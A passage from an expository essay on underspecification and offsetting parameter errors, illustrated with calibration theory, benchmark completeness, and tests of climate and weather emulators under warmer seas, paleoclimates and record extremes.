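Held-out tests cannot tell β and δ apart because the two are not separately identifiable. For any value of β, the curve δ(x) = real output − βx makes the sum βx + δ(x) match reality perfectly. Even unlimited data would reveal only the sum over the observed range, not how to divide it between β and δ. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, point out that this is true of calibration in general. For any parameter value, some discrepancy curve will make the model fit unless the discrepancy is constrained.

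Knowledge from outside the data can help separate the parameter from the discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter only with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version, the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort, and the slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, roughly as anyone who knows about friction would expect. With assumptions of this kind, the estimates rise to 0.641 and 0.638.

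*Physical Parameter Calibration* tries a weaker assumption, that the discrepancy averages a stated amount over a stated range. This makes β identifiable, but the estimate depends on the amount and range chosen. Assuming an average of zero gives 0.574 over the whole range and 0.629 over efforts from 0.2 to 1. Getting exactly 0.650 requires a number computed from the true answer. A parameter can therefore be identifiable under an assumption but estimated incorrectly if the assumption is wrong.

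Li and Xiong extend this method and report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chipmaking at temperatures far beyond those used in training. They attribute this accuracy to better estimates of the physical parameters. In the simple machine, though, a better estimate of β would improve predictions at high effort only if the correction for friction also extrapolated well.

### Many models with the same score

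Underspecification is common in neural networks because training can produce many different models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The paper uses F* for the set of models that a training procedure could return with nearly equal error on held-out cases. If the procedure selects models only by that error, it returns an arbitrary member of F*, even if another member is right about what matters in use.

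In the linear example, F* is an ellipse of coefficient pairs around the true pair (2, 1). If a root-mean-square error of up to 0.14 counts as nearly perfect and the correlation is 0.99, the ellipse runs from (1, 2) to (3, 0) and is about 14 times as long as it is wide.

To detect underspecification in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues kept the model design and the training data fixed and varied only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They confirmed that the resulting models had equivalent held-out scores and then gave them stress tests of three kinds:

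- Stratified tests compare performance across subgroups of an ordinary test set.
- Shifted tests are out-of-distribution tests, for example on photographs with added noise.
- Contrastive tests alter one input at a time and check whether the output changes as it should.

They ran this procedure in four case studies, on computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and worked through three simpler models, one of them from medical genomics. They found underspecification in every application, shown by differences on the stress tests between models that had performed about equally well on held-out cases. These differences would not have appeared if the new conditions had simply made the task equally harder for all the models.

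This spread distinguishes underspecification from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, in which a model must be faulty to get the best possible score on the training distribution. Their example, which resembles the chest drain, is the ink marks that surgeons draw around skin lesions they already consider cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so the best-scoring model has to use them, and retraining with a new seed would reproduce the fault. The simple machine is also a structural failure, because every fit to the same range approaches the same wrong β. The swapped coefficients are a case of underspecification. Comparing several trained copies can therefore reveal that at least some are wrong, but close agreement doesn't show that any of them is right.

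### Whether a benchmark settles a decision

People usually consult a benchmark in order to decide something, such as whether to use a model or which chemical to develop. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, a preprint, ask whether the benchmark's evidence is enough to determine that decision. Let E(s) be everything the benchmark records about a candidate s, and D(s) the right decision about it. The benchmark is complete for the decision if there is some rule φ such that

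D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate s

This is true if and only if the right decision is always the same for candidates with identical evidence, so a single pair with identical evidence but different right decisions makes it false.

Linear models with coefficients (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0) can get the same held-out score, even though only the first is fit for use where the inputs move in opposite directions. With noise of standard deviation 1 and an input correlation of 0.99, their root-mean-square errors are 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01, so a leaderboard that reports one decimal place gives all three the same score. No statistic computed from that rounded score alone can separate them. Mansouri and Arai prove in general that if a property is not a function of a test result, it isn't a function of anything computed from that result alone. This also applies to confidence intervals and calibration measures,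 unless they bring in new information.

Mansouri and Arai measured the problem in a synthetic setting where each candidate had several numerical properties. The benchmark measured properties that spanned three dimensions, and the decision depended on another property that was partly or mostly independent of those three. They used conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors so that it contains the truth a chosen share of the time, here 95%. The intervals contained the truth 94.98% of the time for the benchmark's own properties, but only 10.07% of the time when applied to the unmeasured property. Intervals calibrated with true values of that property contained the truth 94.42% of the time.

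Intervals with an added term for what the benchmark had missed reached 94.91%. When the benchmark error is zero, that term is all that remains:

|true value − estimate| ≤ R · g

In this bound, g is the size of the component that the benchmark doesn't measure, and R limits how far candidates with the same benchmark results can differ. The unmeasured component plays a similar role to the flat directions of S, in which a large difference leaves the score unchanged. With no benchmark error, the bound settled the decision for 100% of candidates at g = 0, 69.9% at g = 0.5 and 45.4% at g = 1. These percentages come from a space that the experimenters constructed, so they knew its geometry. Someone with a real benchmark would have to measure or assume R and g, and the intervals would be only as reliable as those values.

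Mansouri and Arai also examined public datasets. In Tox21, a collection of laboratory toxicity tests, they used the results of seven tests as the evidence and based the decision on an eighth, which measures activation of a cell-stress pathway known as p53. They grouped compounds by their seven results, and 97.9% of the groups were mixed, with both positive and negative outcomes on the eighth test. But giving every compound the majority outcome of its group produced wrong decisions in only 1.19% of cases, because one exceptional compound is enough to make a group mixed.

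The preprint's remedy is to decide the clear cases at once and measure the missing property for the rest. Wrong decisions in Tox21 fell to 0.027%, but the rule decided only 0.66% of compounds without the extra measurement, so nearly all the improvement came from running the eighth test. The gain was larger in JARVIS, a materials database, where the benchmark covered a material's formation energy and the decision concerned its electronic band gap. Wrong decisions there fell from 20.3% to 0.128%, with 2.46% of materials decided immediately. The preprint calculates that the extra measurements are worthwhile if each costs less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision in JARVIS, or 1.18% in Tox21.

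A correct assumption can sometimes replace an added measurement. In another synthetic experiment, a correct formula linking the hidden property to the measured one raised the share of settled decisions from 16.1% to 97.0%. The formula played the same role as O'Hagan's assumptions about friction, and it would have been just as harmful if it had been false.

### Does regularisation choose the right solution?

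Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, usually for large parameter values, and gives many underspecified problems a single solution. Someone might therefore object that training doesn't pick arbitrarily from F*, and that a preference for small or simple solutions will tend to find the true one.

In the linear example with perfectly correlated inputs, the data require only that the coefficients add up to 3. A penalty on the sum of their squares selects 1.5 and 1.5, where it equals 4.5, compared with 5 for the true pair or the swapped pair. This result is closer to the truth than the swapped pair, but the penalty would have selected the same coefficients if the true ones had been 3 and 0. When the correlation is −0.99, the model with coefficients of 1.5 has an error of 1.00, barely below the output's normal variation of 1.02. A penalty on the absolute values doesn't distinguish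 between non-negative pairs that add up to 3, since it equals 3 for all of them.

Developers normally set the strength of a penalty by checking predictions on held-out cases from the training distribution, where all these pairs of offsetting parameters score almost the same. A penalty picks the right pair if it reflects something true about the world, but then the choice depends on that outside knowledge rather than on the held-out score.

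Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tried this with medical knowledge. They used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer, 74.9% of whom were alive ten years later, and trained models to predict that outcome from 23 features. Clinicians expect that, all else equal, a more advanced cancer stage never raises the chance of survival. A neural network and a tree-based model trained on the same data both violated this expectation, in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should affect survival in only one direction and built the answers into the tree-based model as constraints. The constrained model performed as well as the unconstrained one, so held-out performance gave no reason to prefer the more plausible model.

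### Do enough data cover everything?

More data help if the model has the right form and the inputs are not perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, however, estimating the difference between the two coefficients as precisely as their sum takes 199 times as many cases. If the two inputs are identical in every record, no amount of data will separate their coefficients. For a model of the wrong form, like the simple machine, more data from the same range only narrow the estimate around the wrong value.

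A modest share of unusual cases, in training and in testing, can expose errors that would stay hidden in any amount of ordinary data. Suppose that a tenth of the cases come from a source where the correlation is −0.99 and the rest from one where it is 0.99. The overall correlation drops to 0.79, and the error of the swapped coefficients rises from 0.14 to 0.64.

Sometimes such cases don't exist, as in recent climate records, where carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together. Covering every combination also soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. If each of the 23 features in the prostate study had only two possible values, there would be about 8.4 million combinations, or 98 for every patient. The data don't need to include them all if the true relation is simple enough, for example if the features have separate effects that add together, but that is again an assumption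 about the world.

### Responses take the place of parameters in neural networks

The linear argument compares fitted coefficients with true ones, but no single weight in a neural network has a true value. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every prediction the same. With a common type of unit, so does doubling the weights that lead into it and halving those that lead out. Two networks can therefore differ in millions of parameters and still compute the same function, so the idea of an offsetting parameter error seems to have no meaning for them.

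But a network still has responses. A response is how much a model's output changes when one input is changed and the others are held fixed. If f is the model, its response to raising the first of two inputs by an amount h is

f(x₁ + h, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂)

If only the first input of a linear model changes, by h, the output changes by h times that input's coefficient, so a wrong coefficient gives a wrong response. For any other model, one can compute the same difference in output without looking at the weights. Rearranging the model's units doesn't affect this difference, and one can compare it with what happens in the world when only the first input changes.

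Held-out tests can miss errors in a model's response to an input, just as they can miss errors in its coefficients. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, and take any function u with u(0) = 0. Adding u(x₁ − x₂) to a model changes none of its predictions or scores on such records, but it can give the model almost any response to a change in x₁ alone. The swapped coefficients are the simplest case, with u(x₁ − x₂) = −(x₁ − x₂). A neural network can represent far more complicated functions u, so it can be wrong in more ways without changing its score.

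The prostate models show how this can happen with real records. The cohort's average cancer stage was 2.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. If stages are whole numbers, roughly nine in ten patients must have been at stage 2. Errors in how a model responded to stage would therefore have affected few predictions, which may partly explain why two models could disagree about it and both perform well. Vallon and colleagues name underspecification as one of several contributors, along with selection bias and noise in the data.

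A model's response to a change in one input can be right or wrong only if there is a fact about what would happen when that input changes alone. Physical laws and controlled experiments provide such facts. For the prostate models, the standard was clinicians' expectations, which are strong evidence about the direction of the response but don't give its exact size. Some changes can't occur, such as a total rising while all its parts stay fixed, so a model's response to them has no true value to match.

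## New combinations of familiar inputs, tested on climate models

Ordinary records often contain no cases in which one input changed while the others stayed fixed, so testing a model's response to that input requires going outside the training distribution. Some of these tests fail to reveal offsetting errors, even when they are very far from the training data.

### Three kinds of distance

A test can use values outside the training range, combine ordinary values in a way that never occurred in training, or come from a setting where the relation between inputs and answers has changed. The table applies each kind of test to the linear model with swapped coefficients. The true coefficients are 2 and 1, and the inputs had a correlation of 0.99 in training.

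| Test case | Inputs | True output | Swapped model (1 and 2) | Correct model (2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Beyond the range | 4 and 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| New combination | 1 and −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Changed relation (second true coefficient now 2) | 1 and 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The swapped model's signed error is x₂ − x₁, so it depends only on the difference between the inputs. When both inputs are 4, each is four standard deviations above the mean, further out than almost any training case, but the prediction is still perfect. Inputs of 1 and −1 are each ordinary, but together they produce an error of −2. In general, if d is the vector of parameter errors and a test moves the inputs by a vector v, the signed error changes by d′v. If v is at right angles to d, the error stays the same, however long v is. A test exposes the offset only if v has a component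 along d, so that the two parameter errors no longer cancel. In the last row the correct model fails too, because the relation has changed.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation between inputs into account by counting standard deviations separately in each direction of the data. It puts the inputs 4 and 4 at a distance of 4 and the inputs 1 and −1 at a distance of 14, so using it would have led to the right test here. With many inputs, though, many combinations are unfamiliar, and a model may be wrong about only a few of them.

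Real tests often mix these kinds. The courier's 20 km trip is beyond the recorded range, and it also means the driving and loading errors no longer offset each other as they did. The climate tests below are also mixed.

### CESM2 and the last ice age

Physical climate models had this kind of problem before anyone trained a neural network to imitate them. A physical model uses the laws of physics to compute winds, temperatures and moisture on a grid. Clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so the model's builders represent them with approximate formulas that have adjustable settings. These settings affect the model's equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-term warming caused by doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide.

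The warming of the twentieth century limits the sensitivity only loosely, because human activity pushed the temperature both ways. Greenhouse gases warmed the planet, while aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning fuel) cooled it by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. In the simplest approximation,

warming = λ · (G − A)

where G is the heating by greenhouse gases and A the cooling by aerosols, both in watts per square metre, and λ is the warming per watt. Suppose G is 2.5. A model with λ = 1.0 and A = 1.5 warms by 1.0°C, and so does a model with λ = 0.8 and A = 1.25. A record of that warming can't show which is right.

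The Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, had large ice sheets and less carbon dioxide but no industrial aerosols. In simulations with CESM1.2, an American climate model, the ice sheets had an effect of −3.2 watts per square metre and the greenhouse gases −2.8. With the total of −6.0, the error in A no longer compensates for the error in λ, so the first of the two models above cools by 6.0°C and the second by 4.8°C.

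CESM2, the next version of that model, reproduced the recent climate well but had an unusually high sensitivity. *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2* puts it at 5.3°C, compared with 3 to 4°C for two predecessors and 1.8 to 5.6°C across the models of its generation. To test whether this was realistic, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, simulated the Last Glacial Maximum. According to UCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation*, the planet ended up more than 11°C colder in the 500-year run than in the pre-industrial climate. That exceeds both the 6.8°C cooling in one simulation with the earlier model, CESM1.2, and the cooling researchers infer from geological evidence. Zhu and colleagues attributed the excess to a strong shortwave cloud feedback, meaning that the sunlight reflected by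 the model's clouds changed too much with temperature. They concluded that CESM2 probably overestimates future warming as well.

In a second paper, *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) swapped old and new cloud formulas and traced the excess to the new formulas for droplets and ice crystals. They removed most of it by deleting an inappropriate upper limit on the number of ice crystals and running the cloud calculation in shorter time steps. The revised model, PaleoCalibr, has a sensitivity of about 4°C, and its clouds respond 20% less to aerosols. It still simulates twentieth-century warming well.

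This is what one would expect if the errors had offset each other, since the sensitivity and the aerosol effect both fell and the model still matched the recorded warming. The evidence is indirect. A glacial climate is also far outside the recorded range of temperatures, so part of the excess may come from a fault that matters only in very cold clouds and that no other error had offset. PaleoCalibr's own glacial simulation is no longer an independent test of the model, because the team used the glacial temperature as a benchmark while revising the model's clouds.

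Glacial cooling isn't a direct measure of climate sensitivity either. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* shows that the ice sheets concentrated the cooling outside the tropics, where feedbacks amplify it, so the climate responded more strongly to glacial conditions than it does to carbon dioxide today. After correcting for this, the glacial evidence alone gives a median sensitivity of 2.4°C, with a 66% range of 1.7 to 3.5°C, and all lines of evidence together give 2.9°C. Even the revised model is at the upper end of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C. The stronger glacial response is a mild case of a changed relation, and anyone who ignored it would mistake part of a real difference between the two climates for model error.

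### Carbon dioxide and sea temperature

An emulator is a machine-learned model that imitates a physical simulator or an observed physical system. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to cover simulated years or decades. Several versions were trained on output from SHiELD, a physical model developed at a US government laboratory. Researchers can run SHiELD under any conditions they choose and use its output as the correct answer when they test the emulator under the same conditions.

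The emulator ACE2-SHiELD learned from simulations of 1940 to 2020, a period when two of its inputs, carbon dioxide concentration and sea surface temperature, both rose. It did well on the historical record, and its predictions accounted for 86 to 88% of the year-to-year variance in SHiELD's global air temperature between 1980 and 2020. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report that when the sea warmed as observed but carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level, the emulator's air temperature rose by only about 0.3 K in 40 years.

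The air temperature near the surface should have risen much more, because it largely follows the temperature of the sea. Physical models reproduce the historical warming from the observed sea temperatures even with carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level. The emulator had therefore given carbon dioxide too much weight and the sea too little, and the two errors had cancelled as long as both inputs rose together. This makes it a real example of the swapped-coefficient model. The emulator did get one response right, keeping the stratosphere, which cools when carbon dioxide increases, at about its 1979 temperature.

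A harsher test warms the whole sea surface by 4 K and leaves carbon dioxide at historical levels. Climate researchers have used such experiments for decades, and *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (2025) calls uniform warming a fundamental benchmark. In ACE2-SHiELD, the air over the oceans warmed only slightly, and the air over land became colder. The change in rainfall was surprisingly realistic, so an evaluator who looked only at rain would have missed the temperature error.

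#### The reverse mismatch

A related emulator, ACE2-SOM, predicts the atmosphere above a simplified ocean whose temperature can change. It was trained on climates that had settled at one, two and four times a recent carbon dioxide concentration, so its training data paired high concentrations with a warm ocean. It did well on a settled climate at three times that concentration. Clark (2024) reported in *ACE2-SOM* that it was also accurate when carbon dioxide rose gradually, apart from sudden shifts in its stratosphere. Both tests used conditions absent from the training data, but in both the ocean warmed roughly in step with carbon dioxide, so the combination of the two was still familiar.

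A sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide breaks the usual link between concentration and ocean temperature, because the ocean takes years to warm. In this test, ACE2-SOM's lower atmosphere reached its final state in about 90 days and its stratosphere in less than 15. The emulator behaved as if a high concentration meant that the ocean was already warm. Its final climate was correct, so a test that compared only the final state would not have detected the error.

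The emulator's rainfall decreased during this jump, as physical models predict, but by about ten times as much. Clark and colleagues found that the emulator got the direction right for the wrong reason. The water in its atmosphere rose by almost 10 mm in 90 days, far more than evaporation could supply, and a built-in correction reduced rainfall to balance the water budget.

A more direct check is to change only the carbon dioxide input while holding the atmosphere and the surface fixed. The infrared radiation leaving the surface should then stay the same, since it depends on the surface's temperature. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) note in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* that ACE2-SOM wrongly changes this radiation.

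#### Training on uncorrelated inputs

Clark and colleagues corrected the confusion by creating the combinations that history lacks. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each. In every run the sea warmed by 1 K per year, while the carbon dioxide concentration jumped to a new random value every 30 days. The value was

X = 2ⁿ · X₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the concentration in 1997. The concentrations could therefore range from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times that level, with no link to the temperature of the sea.

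The team trained two groups of new emulators, each on 90 years of simulated weather. One group's training data included these runs, while the other's had extra years of the ordinary kinds instead. Both groups also differed from the older emulators in design and loss function.

| Test | Older emulator | New design, ordinary data | New design, with random carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide fixed at 1979 level | Warms by only about 0.3 K | Air near the surface roughly right, stratosphere too cold | Accurate |
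| Sea warmed by 4 K | Land cools, oceans warm too little | Better, but still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22 K |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled | Jumps almost at once towards the final climate | Slower, but still too fast | Close to SHiELD |

The middle column shows why a mild test isn't enough. Trained on ordinary data, the new design did reasonably well when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level, a small mismatch, but failed when the mismatch was large. The comparison is limited because the random runs both broke the correlation and widened the range of carbon dioxide, from at most four times the reference level to as much as 16 times. Clark and colleagues attribute part of the stratosphere's cold bias to the narrower range in the ordinary data. The range can't explain all the failures, since the emulators trained on ordinary data also adjusted the stratosphere too quickly at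 concentrations in their training data.

The team had also tried correcting the temperature at each step so that the atmosphere conserved energy. This slowed the jump after a quadrupling, but the jump was still too fast. The correction only ensures that the energy budget balances, which it can do even when the amounts of heat entering and leaving are wrong. Once the random runs were in the training data, the emulators approximately conserved energy without the correction.

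Even the best emulator had other faults. In one of four 1,000-year runs, it behaved normally until year 506, then lost nearly all the water in its stratosphere and warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years. Clark and colleagues don't know why, but tests with other versions suggest that neither the random runs nor the energy rule was the main cause. The remedy also requires a simulator. Nobody can make the real sea warm while carbon dioxide varies at random, so observations can't provide this training data.

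### Eight emulators trained on observed weather

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight machine-learned models from six groups using ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. The models were supposed to train on 1979 to 2014 and then simulate 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperature and sea ice. The last ten years therefore served as a held-out test, although one model, DLESyM, was developed using data from the first year and a half of that period.

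The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input. Because it rises steadily, a model can use it as a clock and memorise when particular events happened, such as the major El Niños (periods of unusual warmth in the tropical Pacific). Leaving it out also prevents its effect from being confused with that of the sea.

The models did very well on the historical record. Their average temperatures, winds and humidity were mostly closer to ERA5 than those of GFDL-CM4, a conventional physical model. This comparison favours them because they were trained on ERA5, while GFDL-CM4 was never tuned to it. Most also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño with slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4. Their results on recent warming were more mixed. Most were too cold in the held-out decade, and several underestimated the warming trend even in the years they had been trained on.

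The organisers then raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 K and by 4 K, and the models' results differed widely. There is no definitive correct result for these warmer seas, but physical models agree that the land should warm, and by more than the ocean. The table groups the models by their response and shows what each one used over land in place of a sea surface temperature.

| Response to a warmer sea | Model | Value used over land |
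|---|---|---|
| Air over the sea warms about as much as the water, land warms more | NeuralGCM-HRD | Separate land values |
| | DLESyM | Interpolated from the sea, warmed with it |
| General warming, with no extra warming over land | ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Constant, not warmed |
| Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land | ACE2.1-ERA5 | Separate land values |
| | cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Constant, not warmed |

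The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD with the same simulated atmosphere underneath.

The last column matters because the test itself could have caused errors. If a model receives a constant value over land, warming only the sea creates an artificial contrast at every coast, unrelated to how a real ocean warms the continents, and this could make a sound model look bad. But ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled the land without receiving a constant value, and the two ArchesWeather models received one and didn't cool the land. Henn and colleagues conclude that the handling of land doesn't necessarily explain the differences and that network design must also play a part.

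Raising the sea temperature by 4 K gives a model some new combinations of familiar inputs and some inputs beyond its training range. Water at 15°C warms to 19°C, which is ordinary elsewhere on Earth, but the warmest tropical water becomes hotter than almost anything in the record. The training data include several El Niños, which would explain how a model can respond well to a warm Pacific but badly to a sea that is warmer everywhere.

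The model still had difficulty learning how the sea affects air temperature after carbon dioxide was removed from its inputs. An earlier version of ACE2.1-ERA5, which had carbon dioxide as an input, reproduced the historical warming, but the version without it did not fully reproduce it. Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. If so, the earlier version's accurate trend depended largely on carbon dioxide and was weak evidence that the model had learned to warm the air when the sea warms. The trend in sea temperature is also small compared with its seasonal and year-to-year changes, as Yermakov and colleagues point out, so errors in the response to slow, worldwide warming add little to the training loss.

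### Hiding inputs during training

In October 2026 Yermakov and colleagues reported a partial fix called masking. At each training step, the method draws a number between 0 and 20, picks that many of the 44 inputs at random, and replaces each with its average value and a marker that it is missing. The emulator still has to predict everything, including the masked quantities, so it can't rely too heavily on any single input.

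The emulator also used a technique called global mean removal. Before each step, the program subtracts the planet's average surface temperature from all the temperature fields and supplies that average as a separate input. In a warmer world, the temperature fields then resemble familiar patterns of departures from the mean, and only the average is outside its usual range. The emulator without masking used this technique too, so the differences below come from masking alone.

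| Error in global air temperature near the surface | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Warming trend, 1979–2008 (K per decade) | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Warming trend, 2015–2024 (K per decade) | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Typical yearly error, 2015–2024 (K) | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Masking removed a little over a third of the trend error in the held-out decade, and it reduced the average error for 47 of 51 predicted quantities. But the emulator still warmed too slowly, and its estimate of the total water in the atmosphere drifted further from ERA5 than before. One or two unusual years can also noticeably change a ten-year trend.

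These figures are for the sea as it was observed, so they don't show whether the masked emulator would still cool the land if the sea were 4 K warmer. The linear example gives a reason to doubt that masking alone would prevent this. Hiding the first input forces a model to predict from the second, and the best prediction is then 2.98 times x₂, because x₂ also stands in for the missing x₁. If the true coefficients were 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, the best prediction would be almost the same, at 2.99 times x₂. Masking removes information from familiar cases but doesn't add a case in which one input rises and the other falls. It may still push a network towards a better solution, as a penalty on large coefficients can, but the data don't guarantee it.

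### A milder test in the mid-Holocene ocean

When an emulator fails in a much warmer climate, it is hard to tell whether it learned the physics incorrectly or received input values outside the range of its training data. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (August 2026), Subel and Zanna looked for a test that avoids the second problem. They trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a CESM2 simulation of the pre-industrial climate, then gave it the winds, surface heating and sunlight from CESM2's simulation of the mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago.

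Carbon dioxide was only slightly lower then, at 264 parts per million instead of 284. The main difference was the Earth's orbit. The planet's axis was tilted slightly more, and the Earth came closest to the Sun at a different time of year, so sunlight was distributed differently across seasons and latitudes. Subel and Zanna call the test out-of-sample because the emulator was not trained on this climate or its seasonal cycle, but in-distribution because nearly all the temperatures and salinities were within the training range. In every region, at most 0.01% of them lay outside it, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of warming from carbon dioxide.

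That use of "in-distribution" refers to the range of individual values. The joint distribution, which is the sense used for the courier and the swapped coefficients, had changed because familiar temperatures now occurred in different months and with different amounts of sunlight. So the test is close to a pure case of new combinations.

The emulator passed the seasonal part of the test. In the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, its change in the seasonal temperature range had a correlation of 0.87 with CESM2's. Two simpler models, which calculated the ocean's state directly from surface conditions without using data from earlier months, reached only 0.13 and 0.27, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean carries heat from one month to the next. But the emulator's change was only about two thirds as large as CESM2's, whereas such emulators reproduced the seasonal range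 almost exactly in the climates they were trained on.

The emulator did less well on the lasting change in temperature. In the tropical Pacific its correlation was 0.64, lower than the 0.77 scored by one of the memoryless models. At depths between 200 and 1,000 metres, the global correlation was 0.01. CESM2's ocean cooled slowly and broadly over the centuries, and the emulator missed this. In parts of the North Pacific, the slow cooling more than offsets local heating at the surface. The emulator had learned only the heating, so it predicted warming where the water should cool.

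Subel and Zanna also gave the emulator a new input, the flow of fresh water into the ocean. The correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.65 in the Pacific but fell from 0.59 to 0.46 in the Southern Ocean. The results hardly changed when they replaced the mid-Holocene freshwater values with pre-industrial ones, so the improvement in the Pacific did not come from a correct response to the new input.

They then compared copies of the emulator saved at different stages of training. Copies with a lower error on ordinary test data were not reliably better at predicting the mid-Holocene change, and the emulator trained on the pre-industrial climate got worse at predicting it late in training. A developer who kept the copy with the best test score could therefore have kept one of the worse copies for predicting that change.

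## Inputs beyond the recorded range, tested on weather models

Warming the whole sea by 4 K gives an emulator both new input values and new combinations of inputs. Record-breaking weather comes closer to testing new values alone, because a record is a value that no earlier observation at that place reached.

Several neural networks trained on ERA5, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, now beat the best physical models on average scores. Researchers usually compare them with the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs this model once at high resolution (HRES) and also as an ensemble (IFS-ENS) of 50 slightly different forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes. A model can have the best average score and still fail on the hottest or stormiest days, because those days add little to the average. Researchers disagree about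 whether the neural networks fail on such days.

Such a failure wouldn't prove that errors had offset each other, and a model with offsetting errors could still pass the test. For example, the linear model with swapped coefficients was exactly right when both inputs were 4, far outside its training range.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest storms from a network's training data and then tested it on such storms. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The network was FourCastNet, and the measure of a storm's strength was air pressure at sea level, which falls as a tropical cyclone intensifies. From ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 the team made five training sets:

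- the complete data
- the data without any sample in which pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed a quarter of the samples and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5
- a control set of the same size that lacked a random quarter of the samples but kept every strong cyclone
- two sets without strong cyclones in one ocean basin only, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic

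The researchers trained 25 networks, five on each training set, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The results for Hurricane Lee (2023), whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours, were typical. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks with complete data predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. The control networks performed similarly. The networks trained without strong cyclones first predicted that Lee would weaken, and they kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, they also predicted weakening when the storm was already stronger at the start of the forecast than any in their training data. The control networks' results rule out the smaller training set as the cause of these errors.

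The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on ordinary global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones, so the usual held-out scores would not have revealed their weakness. This is probably not a case of offsetting errors. The networks had no examples of how a cyclone grows that strong, and nothing suggests that a second error was compensating for this.

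The training data for these networks still included pressures below 988 hPa from deep storms outside the tropics, but not in combination with the winds and moisture of a tropical storm. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds close to the centre, while storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts. Networks trained without the strong cyclones of just one basin did much better there, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they matched the networks trained on complete data.

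Sun and colleagues also checked whether the wind around a cyclone approximately balanced the pressure gradient and the rotational forces, as it should above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. This balance holds in ERA5, but it failed in the forecasts within about 200 km of the centre. It failed even for networks trained on complete data, which had predicted the pressure fairly well. Scoring pressure and wind separately can't detect this mismatch.

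### A record in Dubai that was ordinary elsewhere

Dubai's rainfall in 2024 was roughly twice the highest amount for the region in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned model, forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The Dubai study, by Sun, Hassanzadeh and three others, attributes this to dynamically similar storms from other regions in the training data, and calls this kind of generalization translocation. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites the study as in press at *Science Advances*.

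The result agrees with what happened when FourCastNet was trained without the cyclones of one basin. It also limits what a test on local records can show. A local record is outside the range for one place, but a global model may have learned from many similar cases elsewhere, so the record can still be close to its training data.

### The case from record-breaking weather

It is hard to generalize from individual storms, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) assembled a large benchmark of records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

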